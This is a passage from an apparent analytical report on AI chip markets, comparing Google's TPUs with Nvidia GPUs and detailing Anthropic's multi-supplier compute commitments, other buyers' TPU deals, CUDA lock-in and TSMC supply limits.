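A popular claim is that TPUs have "3–5x better performance per watt" than GPUs. AI News Today gives a range of 2–5 times for AI work. Google's launch announcements for Ironwood and the eighth generation don't support either range, because they compare the chips only with earlier TPUs. Ironwood and Blackwell have similar power draw and 8-bit speed, so a threefold lead is very unlikely. A TPU might have such a lead over an old GPU, or on a task that suits it unusually well, but neither would justify a general claim.

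The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* credits Ironwood with 2.8 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's H100. Ironwood's peak 8-bit speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, so for the figure to hold on that measure, Ironwood would have to draw less power than the H100. That seems inconsistent with Ironwood needing as much power as the newer Blackwell, unless the comparison counts different equipment for each chip. Even if the figure is right, it compares Ironwood with a chip from the Hopper generation, which Nvidia has since replaced twice.

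ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* gives a third number, 29.3 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per watt, which is almost certainly a mistake. At that rate, a full pod would need about 1.5 megawatts instead of nearly 10. The number probably comes from Google's claim of a nearly thirtyfold improvement since 2018, with the wrong unit attached.

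### Does Nvidia produce the most tokens per watt?

Huang told Patel in April that Nvidia had "the highest tokens per watt architecture in the world". InferenceX, the benchmark he recommended, could not confirm this because Google had not yet entered a TPU. Google's claims don't contradict him either, since a TPU can do twice as much work per watt as its predecessor and still do less than a GPU.

The later evidence supports Huang's claim most strongly for fast responses and 4-bit models, where Nvidia's newest racks have their largest advantages. It supports the claim less for 8-bit models at slow response speeds, where Ironwood slightly outperformed the B200 per chip. Given Vera Rubin's gains over the GB300, Nvidia probably leads Ironwood in general, but those gains don't show how Rubin compares with TPU 8i.

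Settling the question would require running the same model on both companies' chips, at the same response speed and answer quality, and measuring the electricity the whole site draws. InferenceX could provide most of this. SemiAnalysis already converts its results for Nvidia's racks into tokens per megawatt, but it uses estimates of the power a site must reserve and assumes the same cooling overhead for every liquid-cooled system. That assumption could hide an advantage if Google's data centres waste less power than most.

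Google used both Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell for its MLPerf training results in November, so it could make a fairer comparison by publishing the energy each used for the same job. An independent test of TPU 8i against Vera Rubin will probably have to wait until customers can rent the Google chip.

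## Why does Anthropic still use Nvidia hardware?

When it announced the April deal, Anthropic (2026) said it would keep training and running Claude on Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs and Trainium. It still uses GPUs mainly because it needs more computing power than it can yet get through its TPU and Trainium contracts, and the chips other companies have available to rent are GPUs. In the third quarter of 2026, rented Nvidia GPUs probably made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill.

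### The agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia

Anthropic made its main agreement with Nvidia in November 2025, five months before the TPU deal. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, while Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic also planned to contract for up to a gigawatt of capacity, initially on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. The two companies agreed to tune Claude for Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips for Claude, so Anthropic's engineers work closely with Nvidia as well as Google.

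Nvidia may not have paid its full $10 billion by April. Anthropic's February funding round included only "a portion" of the two companies' money. According to Futurum, Nvidia also bought shares in a separate $26 billion placement around Anthropic's stock-market listing in November. Nvidia's stake gains value if Anthropic does well, even if it does so using TPUs.

Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that an October draft of the S-1 put the Azure contract at $31 billion. According to the amended version of 2 November, Anthropic has to spend at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033. Sean points out that Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This could matter because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

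### Renting GPUs from SpaceX

Anthropic rents far more Nvidia computing capacity from SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In May 2026, Anthropic took over more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had used for its own models. The deal soon expanded. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX's listing documents put the number of Nvidia chips at 325,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*.

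By October, further agreements had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Once SpaceX delivers everything, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Its minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined averages about $34 billion a year.

But Anthropic may not use the GPUs for long. Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other. If either side ended both agreements at the first opportunity, they would be over by the end of May, and Anthropic would have paid less than $25 billion from October onwards. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk's statement in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", so the short terms don't show that Anthropic wanted to stop using GPUs.

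Anthropic paid about twice as much per megawatt for this capacity as recent deals for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems cost, even though its chips were older and did less work per watt. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips, 325,000 chips need about 440 megawatts, so $1.25 billion a month is roughly $34 million per megawatt a year. The Vera Rubin deals cost about $16 million, according to 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm. Anthropic most likely paid more because SpaceX could supply the chips immediately.

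SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it is Anthropic. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense that quarter was $9.86 billion, so SpaceX's GPUs would account for about 51% of it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noticed in *Anthropic, Amended* that the payment also matches the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term computing, but didn't conclude that the two sums are the same money. If they are, the expensive computing that Anthropic blamed for its operating loss ran on Nvidia GPUs.

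IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) took the Colossus 1 deal as evidence that Nvidia still dominated the largest AI systems. It argued that Anthropic's largest new capacity agreement was still for GPUs, even though Anthropic depended heavily on Amazon and Google, which both make alternatives. But the deal wasn't the largest, since it covered 300 megawatts, less than a tenth of the TPU capacity announced a month earlier. IDC was right that Anthropic couldn't get enough computing quickly without GPUs. However, xAI had already bought the chips at Colossus 1, so Nvidia didn't make a new sale when Anthropic rented them.

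### Amazon, AMD and the smaller clouds

Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, has supplied it with large clusters of Trainium chips through Project Rainier. In April 2026, two weeks after the TPU announcement, the companies agreed a much larger deal, worth more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Augment. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at the time and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

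In the amended S-1, Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon is $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, or $11.0 billion a year. At 22V's figure of $16 million per megawatt for Vera Rubin, that annual minimum would pay for only about 0.7 gigawatts. Trainium is probably cheaper, but it is unlikely to be seven times cheaper, so Anthropic would have to spend far more than the minimum to use all 5 gigawatts. The cloud minimums are therefore a poor guide to how much of each chip Anthropic will use.

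Anthropic added a fourth kind of chip through a deal with AMD in July 2026. Its April announcement listed three, and by October its S-1 also included AMD's GPUs. AMD's chips are the closest substitute for Nvidia's because they are also programmable GPUs. If Anthropic keeps Nvidia hardware for work that doesn't suit a TPU or Trainium, AMD could compete for some of that work. The commitment isn't firm yet because it depends on "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms".

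Anthropic has also turned to neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Its two largest neocloud contracts are with Nscale and Lambda, and 22V links both to Vera Rubin. Both contracts looked doubtful by the time of the listing. Nick Patience, an analyst at Futurum, wrote on 19 November that Anthropic could end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda had missed a deadline for leasing a site. Up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depended on financing that Nscale had not yet found.

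Nvidia could help such companies borrow, but it has become more cautious. Patience reports that under its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, Nvidia promised only "disciplined and selective" support once a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity. Broadcom, by contrast, is lending to Anthropic and supporting the banks that finance its TPUs.

Anthropic has several smaller arrangements. The news site Forkast describes a $10 billion, six-year deal for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems in Norway. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two other contracts. One, with CoreWeave, is reported at $6.8 billion and appears in a CoreWeave press release but not in CoreWeave's securities filings. The other, with the cloud company Akamai, is worth about $11.6 billion over seven years and appears in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

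### Commitments by supplier

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion in its amended S-1 of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table lists the largest computing contracts, with the latest reported figure for each. The total also covers buildings, power and smaller suppliers.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Chips |
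|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | about $161.2 billion | five years | TPUs |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | not specified |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | not specified; the April deal was for Trainium |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | not specified; the 2025 agreement was for Nvidia systems |
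| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | not reported | not specified; Vera Rubin according to 22V |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | not reported | not specified; Vera Rubin according to 22V |
| AMD | not reported | not reported | AMD GPUs |
| Google and others, outside the total | an estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | TPUs |

Of the Nvidia-based contracts in the table, only Microsoft's, at $44.9 billion, is comparable to the minimum that Anthropic owes Google. Together the contracts add up to about $245 billion, more than the Broadcom leases, if all of Microsoft's, Nscale's and Lambda's capacity uses Nvidia chips. But $200 billion of that is either with SpaceX, under terms that let either side leave, or with Nscale and Lambda, which may never deliver.

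Anthropic also has conditional contracts with suppliers that aren't Nvidia-based. In early November, it classed $213.8 billion of its commitments as conditional, nearly all of it due after September 2027. Even so, Nvidia-based computing makes up a large share of what Anthropic uses now but a much smaller share of its firm commitments for future purchases.

### Why Anthropic wants several kinds of chip

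In its S-1, quoted by Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic wrote that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In a Futurum survey in November, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits were allowances in the customers' own subscription plans, so the survey is only a rough measure of the chip shortage.

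Anthropic's planning makes computing shortages likely. The company arranges capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. If its forecasts are well calibrated, demand will exceed the plan about nine times out of ten, and Anthropic will have to find more capacity at short notice.

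Nvidia benefits from these last-minute purchases because many companies rent out its GPUs, and code written for CUDA runs on all of them with little change. Far fewer companies supply TPUs, and Anthropic has to order most of its TPUs long in advance. Nvidia would keep this advantage even if TPUs cost less per token and did more work per watt.

Having several suppliers also protects Anthropic from those that sell competing AI products, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to "inform their competitive strategies". Because Anthropic can run Claude on both Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, it can refuse a bad offer for either. The suppliers have less direct control than the size of their investments suggests, because Anthropic's strategic partners hold mostly non-voting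 shares, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). Patience notes that the big cloud companies still have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs because they own most of the capacity.

Anthropic explained in April that it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them", but it hasn't published which work runs on which chips. Based on public tests, it might use Nvidia's newest racks for the fastest responses and Ironwood for slower ones. But Anthropic rented Colossus 1 for both training and inference, so it doesn't seem to use GPUs only for work that TPUs can't do. Because it is so short of computing capacity, it will probably run whatever work is waiting on whichever chips are free.

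Anthropic also said using different platforms makes Claude more reliable for customers. If one cloud has an outage or a new chip arrives late, Anthropic can move some work elsewhere. But a long stoppage at TSMC's factories would still hold up both GPUs and TPUs.

Finally, Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and in April it said that no other leading model was available on all three. Many large companies prefer to buy AI through the cloud they already use. Microsoft has neither TPUs nor Trainium, so to serve Azure customers from Microsoft's own data centres, Anthropic mostly has to use Nvidia GPUs. If it stopped using Nvidia hardware completely, it could therefore lose customers as well as computing capacity.

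### What it costs to support them all

Each kind of chip needs its own low-level software, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD each have their own compilers and tools. Engineers write kernels, short programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, and arrange the data to suit the chip's memory and the connections between chips. A compiler translates the rest of the model into the chip's instructions. When Anthropic changes Claude's design, its engineers have to adapt the software to every platform and test it there, because small differences in rounding or the order of calculations can change Claude's answers.

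Anthropic also built software that decides which chips and which cloud each piece of work runs on. Anthropic calls this a "proprietary orchestration layer" in its S-1, and told investors that it took years of significant investment. The software helps keep costs down, but a new AI company couldn't easily copy the arrangement.

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent requests to the wrong servers. The other two were specific to TPUs. One of these was an error in the setup of some TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Claude could put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

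The remaining bug came from the TPU compiler. Claude chooses each token from a list of candidates ranked by probability. Anthropic's code calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to make them run faster on the TPU. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most likely, and the best candidate could drop off the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed another bug in a fast approximate method of finding the top candidates. The method gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

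The bugs were hard to trace partly because they produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints didn't point to a single cause. They show that each added platform brings its own faults and makes other faults harder to diagnose. They don't show that TPUs are less reliable than GPUs, since Nvidia's software has bugs too.

Anthropic can afford to use several kinds of chips because it spreads the cost of its engineers over a very large number of them. Most companies can't, so they have good reason to choose one kind.

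### A smaller share of a larger budget

Anthropic still uses GPUs, so it isn't switching completely to TPUs, but Nvidia could still lose much of its share of Anthropic's chips. In September 2026, 22V Research estimated that Nvidia's share would peak in 2027 and that custom chips from Broadcom would make up more than 70% of Anthropic's chips by the end of the decade, with Nvidia, Amazon and AMD sharing the rest. This is one firm's forecast, and 22V warned that many variables affect it, but it is consistent with Anthropic's contracts, in which the firmest large commitments are for TPUs and Trainium.

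Nvidia's sales could still grow even if its share of Anthropic's compute spending fell. Anthropic spent on compute at an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter, of which perhaps $20 billion was for Nvidia-based computing. If Nvidia's share fell from 50% to 15% and total spending doubled to $80 billion, spending on Nvidia-based computing would drop to $12 billion. If total spending rose to $160 billion at the same 15% share, spending on Nvidia-based computing would rise to $24 billion, though most of the new money would go elsewhere.

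The SpaceX contracts will be an early test, because they are expensive and Anthropic has told investors that it intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up these contracts first. Nvidia wouldn't lose revenue immediately, since SpaceX would still own the GPUs and could use them or rent them to someone else. Nvidia would lose sales only if SpaceX couldn't find enough work for the GPUs and ordered fewer new ones.

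## Is Anthropic an exception, or are other buyers moving to TPUs?

Anthropic is an exception in the size of its TPU orders, but it isn't the only large customer outside Google. By early December 2026, Meta had reportedly signed one contract to rent TPUs and was close to signing two more. Oracle had announced it would offer TPUs on its cloud, and OpenAI reportedly planned to buy some. Among these three companies, the only published capacity is Meta's 375 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 5 gigawatts Broadcom expects to supply to Anthropic for 2027.

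### What Huang claimed

In April, Huang told Patel that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend". He said that TPU growth was "100% Anthropic" and that the same was true of Trainium, then extended the claim to custom chips in general.

He attributed Anthropic's choice to Google's and Amazon's investments in the company. He said his mistake was not understanding that no venture capital firm would put $5–10 billion into an AI laboratory, but that even if he had understood this, Nvidia probably couldn't have invested that much at the time.

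Google itself is an exception to the "100% Anthropic" claim. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects Google to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of processors a year for several years. The claim can therefore be tested only on TPUs that other companies use.

His explanation also implies two predictions that can be checked against later events. If Anthropic chose TPUs because it needed Google's money, a company that can pay for its own chips, such as Meta, should have much less reason to choose them. And if suppliers' investments decide which chips a laboratory uses, a laboratory with Nvidia's money, such as OpenAI, should stay with Nvidia.

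| Buyer | Agreement | Status in early December 2026 | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Multi-year TPU rental from Google Cloud | Signed, according to press reports in February | Billions of dollars |
| Meta | Five-year TPU lease from Crux AI | Close to signing, according to press reports in December | About 375 megawatts, tens of billions of dollars |
| Meta | Another TPU deal with Google Cloud | Close to signing, according to press reports in December | Possibly tens of billions of dollars |
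| Oracle | TPUs for customers of its cloud from 2027 | Announced in October | None |
| OpenAI | Purchase of TPUs | Only a reported plan, from October | None |

### Meta doesn't need Google's money

Meta's first reported contract came in February 2026, almost two months before Huang's interview. Meta agreed to rent TPUs from Google for several years to develop new AI models, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*, citing the news site The Information. Meta was also considering buying TPUs for its own data centres from 2027. Meta and Google declined to comment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Meta signs multi billion dollar deal to rent Google AI chips* (2026).

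Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* suggests that Meta has since moved from only renting TPU time on Google's cloud to running TPUs in its own data centers. This takes more commitment, because Meta has to provide the power, cooling and staff.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to two more deals. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes one as a five-year lease from Crux AI, a new company backed by Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. The other is with Google Cloud. Each could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but the companies were still negotiating the terms. The reported value of the Crux lease is plausible. At the $16 million per megawatt a year that 22V Research found for recent Vera Rubin deals, 375 megawatts would cost $6 billion a year, or $30 billion over five years.

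Huang's explanation for Anthropic doesn't apply to Meta, a very profitable advertising company that doesn't depend on Google for investment. That makes these deals better evidence of outside demand for TPUs than their size suggests.

Meta's TPU contracts are weaker evidence that it is leaving Nvidia. In the month of its first TPU contract, Meta also agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and AMD said it would sell Meta up to $60 billion of AI chips. Meta seems to be taking whatever computing it can get from several suppliers. Some of it may not be for Meta's own models. 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news agency, mentions that Meta has been exploring a cloud business that would sell spare capacity to other companies.

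### How Google finances TPU sales

Crux AI is one of several ways Google helps other companies buy TPUs and rent them out. Blackstone put $5 billion into Crux, which plans to rent out 500 megawatts of TPUs in 2027. Meta's lease would take about 75% of that. According to 财联社, Crux has also asked its banks to raise its loan from $22 billion to $29 billion, saying that demand is higher than it expected. The larger loan would be almost six times Blackstone's investment, so the lenders would depend heavily on tenants paying their rent. A long lease to a company as rich as Meta would give them much more security.

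Google also offers neoclouds guarantees. A neocloud usually borrows to build or fill a data centre and repays the loan from its customers' fees. Lenders charge a young company high interest, or refuse to lend, because it might fail. If Google promises to cover the site's rent when the neocloud can't, lenders can rely partly on Google's credit and charge less interest. Google supported Fluidstack this way in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 on the guarantees it offers neoclouds. In July, Chen (2026) wrote in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* that Google was courting neoclouds that had built their businesses around Nvidia.

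Nvidia used similar methods first. Huang told Patel that the neocloud CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and was backing it for up to $6.3 billion more.

Google's support makes a neocloud's TPU order weaker evidence of demand, because the neocloud risks less of its own money if nobody rents the chips. A neocloud might also rent its TPUs to Anthropic, in which case its order wouldn't represent a new user. Better evidence is a long lease by a company that plans to use the chips itself and has to pay for them even if it doesn't.

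The Decoder reports that Google Cloud executives started the year with a goal for TPU sales of up to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue, or about $20 billion. Anthropic's contract with Google is worth at least about $16.5 billion a year on average. If most of that pays for TPUs, Google could come close to its goal with Anthropic alone.

### Oracle will run TPUs in its own cloud

Oracle and Google announced on 27 October that Oracle's cloud would offer TPUs (Oracle, 2026). Deutscher (2026) reports in *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* that this will be the first time Google has supplied the chips to another hyperscaler. Oracle will start installing them in 2027 and add more over several years. Parekh reports that it will offer both TPU 8t and TPU 8i, but *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the models, capacity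 and prices as undisclosed.

The plan also tests Huang's claim to Patel that companies with home-built chips have to operate the systems themselves, because the designs aren't flexible enough for anyone else. Oracle intends to operate Google's chips itself. Its TPUs will exchange data through Google's own links and optical switches, while Oracle's network will connect them to the rest of the data centre. If the installation works well, other clouds will have a model to copy, but if it needs constant help from Google's engineers, Huang will have been at least partly right.

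Oracle's customers will also be able to use both GPUs and TPUs within one cloud. Mahesh Thiagarajan, who runs Oracle's cloud infrastructure, said they could choose the best hardware for each job on performance, throughput and cost, according to 财联社's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026). Customers that don't want to depend on Google, which sells competing AI models, will be able to rent TPUs without signing up to its cloud. Google will still design the chips and their software.

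But Oracle's order may not add a new TPU user. According to Parekh, The Information reported that Oracle is buying the TPUs for large customers it shares with Google. Neither company named them. Parekh implies, but does not say, that OpenAI is one of them by noting that Oracle is a major supplier of its computing. If OpenAI is the main customer, the Oracle announcement and the OpenAI report describe the same demand, and counting both would exaggerate the spread of TPUs.

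### OpenAI takes Nvidia's money and looks at TPUs

Huang told Patel in April that OpenAI's computing was "vastly Nvidia". On the day of Oracle's announcement, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, citing one person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also cited one person, possibly the same one. OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither report gives a price or quantity. Parekh writes that OpenAI itself said it planned to buy TPUs, which goes further than either report.

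OpenAI's past behaviour is a good reason for caution. In June 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs, but OpenAI soon said it had no active plans to use them in its products, according to *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). Parekh adds that OpenAI made a new deal with Nvidia around that time. A company negotiating with Nvidia benefits from reports that it might buy elsewhere, even if it never does.

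The 2026 plan looks somewhat more serious. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its most advanced models to TPUs for both training and inference. Parekh takes this as proof of a whole team, but a job advertisement costs almost nothing compared with an order for chips. A signed contract with a minimum payment would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI's plans with Nvidia are far larger than its reported interest in TPUs. In August 2026, Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, according to Parekh. That is about one and a half times the $400 billion Parekh counts in Anthropic's TPU-linked commitments, which include some spending with Google that may not be for TPUs. 财联社 reports that Huang put OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia capacity at about 12 gigawatts, which could expand to about 16. Huang's figures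 come from Nvidia, the seller, and a long-term commitment can change if OpenAI's revenue disappoints.

A TPU purchase could hurt Nvidia most in the extra 4 gigawatts. If the $600 billion pays for the first 12 gigawatts, each gigawatt costs about $50 billion, and the extra four would be worth about $200 billion. OpenAI could give that business to Google and still keep its whole commitment to Nvidia.

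Nvidia is also using its own finances to keep OpenAI as a customer. Patel mentioned reports that Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI by April. In August it agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, which will use only Nvidia's chips, according to Parekh. Credit support generally means that one company promises to cover some of another's obligations if the other can't pay. Huang had told Patel in April that Nvidia didn't want to be in the financing business, but the Ohio agreement fits better with his promise not to lose another Anthropic.

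Nvidia's support secured the Ohio site, so Huang was right that suppliers' money can influence which chips a laboratory uses. Even so, OpenAI was reportedly looking for TPUs about two months later. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would lose future sales and, because of its support, might also have to cover part of the project's debts.

### Custom chips that aren't TPUs

OpenAI and Meta also buy custom chips from Broadcom that are unrelated to Google. Huang's claim that there is "only one Anthropic" covered all custom chips, so these purchases are evidence against it even if neither company buys another TPU.

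OpenAI unveiled its first chip, an inference chip called Jalapeño, in June 2026 and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Deutscher reports that OpenAI said in August Jalapeño could run some open-source models 1.5 times faster than competing chips, and that Oracle plans to offer the chip on its cloud. Meta's chip, MTIA, runs trained AI models and recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that users see. According to Wheatley, Tan said in September that Jalapeño shipments would continue and that Broadcom expected to ship MTIA in production quantities.

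Meta's MTIA chips could take work from Nvidia's GPUs even if no other company wanted to use them. Meta knows exactly which calculations its recommendation systems need, so it can design the chips for only those. It also writes the software for its own systems, so MTIA doesn't need a large community of outside programmers.

Huang answered that companies have cancelled many custom chips because it's hard to build something better than Nvidia's and to keep improving it every year. That is a fair warning about Jalapeño, which is a first attempt, while Google has had more than a decade to improve the TPU. But a custom chip that doesn't beat Nvidia's best GPU is still worth building if it does a particular job more cheaply or is available when GPUs aren't.

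Jalapeño and MTIA compete with TPUs too. If OpenAI runs most of its inference on Jalapeño, it will need fewer TPUs for inference. The job advertisement also mentioned training, which Jalapeño isn't designed for, so TPUs could still be useful to OpenAI for training.

### How much of the demand is still Anthropic's?

Huang said all the growth came from Anthropic, and Anthropic will probably still account for most of the outside demand in 2027. Crux plans to rent out 500 megawatts that year, including Meta's 375. If Oracle, together with Meta's second deal with Google Cloud, adds a full gigawatt, which is only a guess, other companies would use 1.5 gigawatts and Anthropic 5, or about 77% of the total. The others would have to use more than 5 gigawatts, ten times what Crux plans to offer, to bring Anthropic's share below half. Anthropic's share for the year will be lower if some of its capacity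 arrives late.

Alphabet hasn't published the figures that would show whether Anthropic is an exception. It reported in October that sales of TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to the growth of Google Cloud, whose revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, described strong demand "across a wide range of customers", according to Parekh. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, mentioned AI laboratories, financial institutions and other businesses. Neither executive gave a breakdown by customer, so one buyer could still account for nearly all the sales.

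Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that the company will record only a small part of its revenue from TPU sales by the end of 2026 and most of it in 2027, according to Constantin. Parekh cites one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. Sales that high would refute Huang only if a good part of them came from companies other than Anthropic.

### Which customers does CUDA hold?

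Nvidia's software may also discourage other buyers from following Anthropic. AI researchers usually write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which provides ready-made building blocks. On an Nvidia GPU, the framework calls Nvidia's libraries, including cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and NCCL for moving data between chips. These libraries run kernels written for Nvidia's chips. A company that moves to TPUs has to replace the Nvidia-specific layers and check that its model still works.

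Huang gave Patel three main reasons why developers stay with CUDA. The first is trust. A model runs on a large amount of other people's code, and Nvidia has tested its part so thoroughly that when something fails, developers can usually assume the mistake is their own. The second is the installed base, which extends even to the chips inside robots. The third is that Nvidia is in every major cloud, so a young company can write its code before it knows which cloud it will use.

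Patel replied that these advantages matter least to Nvidia's biggest customers, who write their own kernels anyway to get the last 5% of performance. OpenAI has Triton, a language for writing kernels that can also produce code for non-Nvidia chips, and Patel said OpenAI used its own software in place of Nvidia's cuBLAS and NCCL. He asked whether Nvidia could keep its high margins if most of its revenue comes from companies like this, which can choose whichever chip offers the most computing per dollar.

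Patel also argued that AI will make kernels easier to write. The task suits AI because a computer can check the result. An AI system can write a kernel, compare its output with that of a version known to be correct, time it and try again thousands of times. Huang said Nvidia also uses "a ton of AI" to write kernels, so AI can improve the software for both GPUs and TPUs. But it also makes switching between them easier, and Nvidia has more to lose from that because far more existing code runs on its GPUs.

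Automatic checking has limits. Anthropic's 2025 TPU bug produced wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a test that didn't cover those cases would have passed the faulty code. AI can make individual kernels much easier to write, but engineers may still have the slower job of making sure that a whole system works for millions of users.

Patel is right about the leading laboratories and the largest technology companies, which can give up the convenience of CUDA for a lower price or earlier delivery. Anthropic already runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and Meta and OpenAI have enough engineers to do the same. In SemiAnalysis' November tests, even Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed with GPUs in mind, ran at a competitive cost on Ironwood.

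Huang is right about most start-ups, university researchers and companies that use GPUs for simulation or other non-AI work. They depend on existing code and can't spread the cost of a software team over a million chips, as Anthropic can.

Companies that run published open models are somewhere in between. They write little low-level code, so they can move to TPUs fairly easily if Google or a specialist firm has already adapted the model they want. In SemiAnalysis' autumn tests, only a handful of models had been adapted, and tuning them took months. These customers would still need GPUs to run a new or unusual model in the first weeks after its release.

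Whether a cloud company can use TPUs instead of GPUs depends on its customers. A company that rents chips by the hour to thousands of customers needs GPUs, because most of those customers already have code written for CUDA. Crux can fill three quarters of its first 500 megawatts with Meta alone, so it only needs software that works for Meta.

Huang's figure of $600 billion for OpenAI also supports Patel's suspicion that a few laboratories use most of the rented computing. Spread over 2026 to 2030, it comes to $120 billion a year, or about 44% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the pace of its January quarter. OpenAI's true share will be smaller, because Nvidia has grown since then and part of the money may go to the companies that assemble the servers. That share is still very large for a single customer, and OpenAI is among the companies that could most easily do without CUDA.

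## Can Google and Broadcom make enough TPUs to take Nvidia's place?

Google and Broadcom are unlikely to make enough TPUs to take Nvidia's place by 2028. Some forecasters expect Google to match or pass Nvidia in the number of AI chips by then, but a TPU has much less computing power than one of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Google can't close that gap simply by ordering more TPUs, because Nvidia and Broadcom depend on the same factories and memory makers, and both have reserved much of their supply in advance. Google and its customers also need finished data centres with enough power to run the chips.

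### Four stages that can hold up a chip

TSMC first makes the processors on 12-inch silicon wafers, dozens to a wafer. The leading AI chips all use its 3- or 5-nanometre processes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for these processes, and that its output of 3-nanometre wafers rose from 244,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 400,000 in the fourth. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the wafers for the ten largest buyers' custom server chips even higher, at nearly 99%.

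The second stage is CoWoS packaging, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. From here to a finished chip takes about eight weeks, and a failed attempt can ruin both the processor and the memory. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI has collected analysts' estimates:

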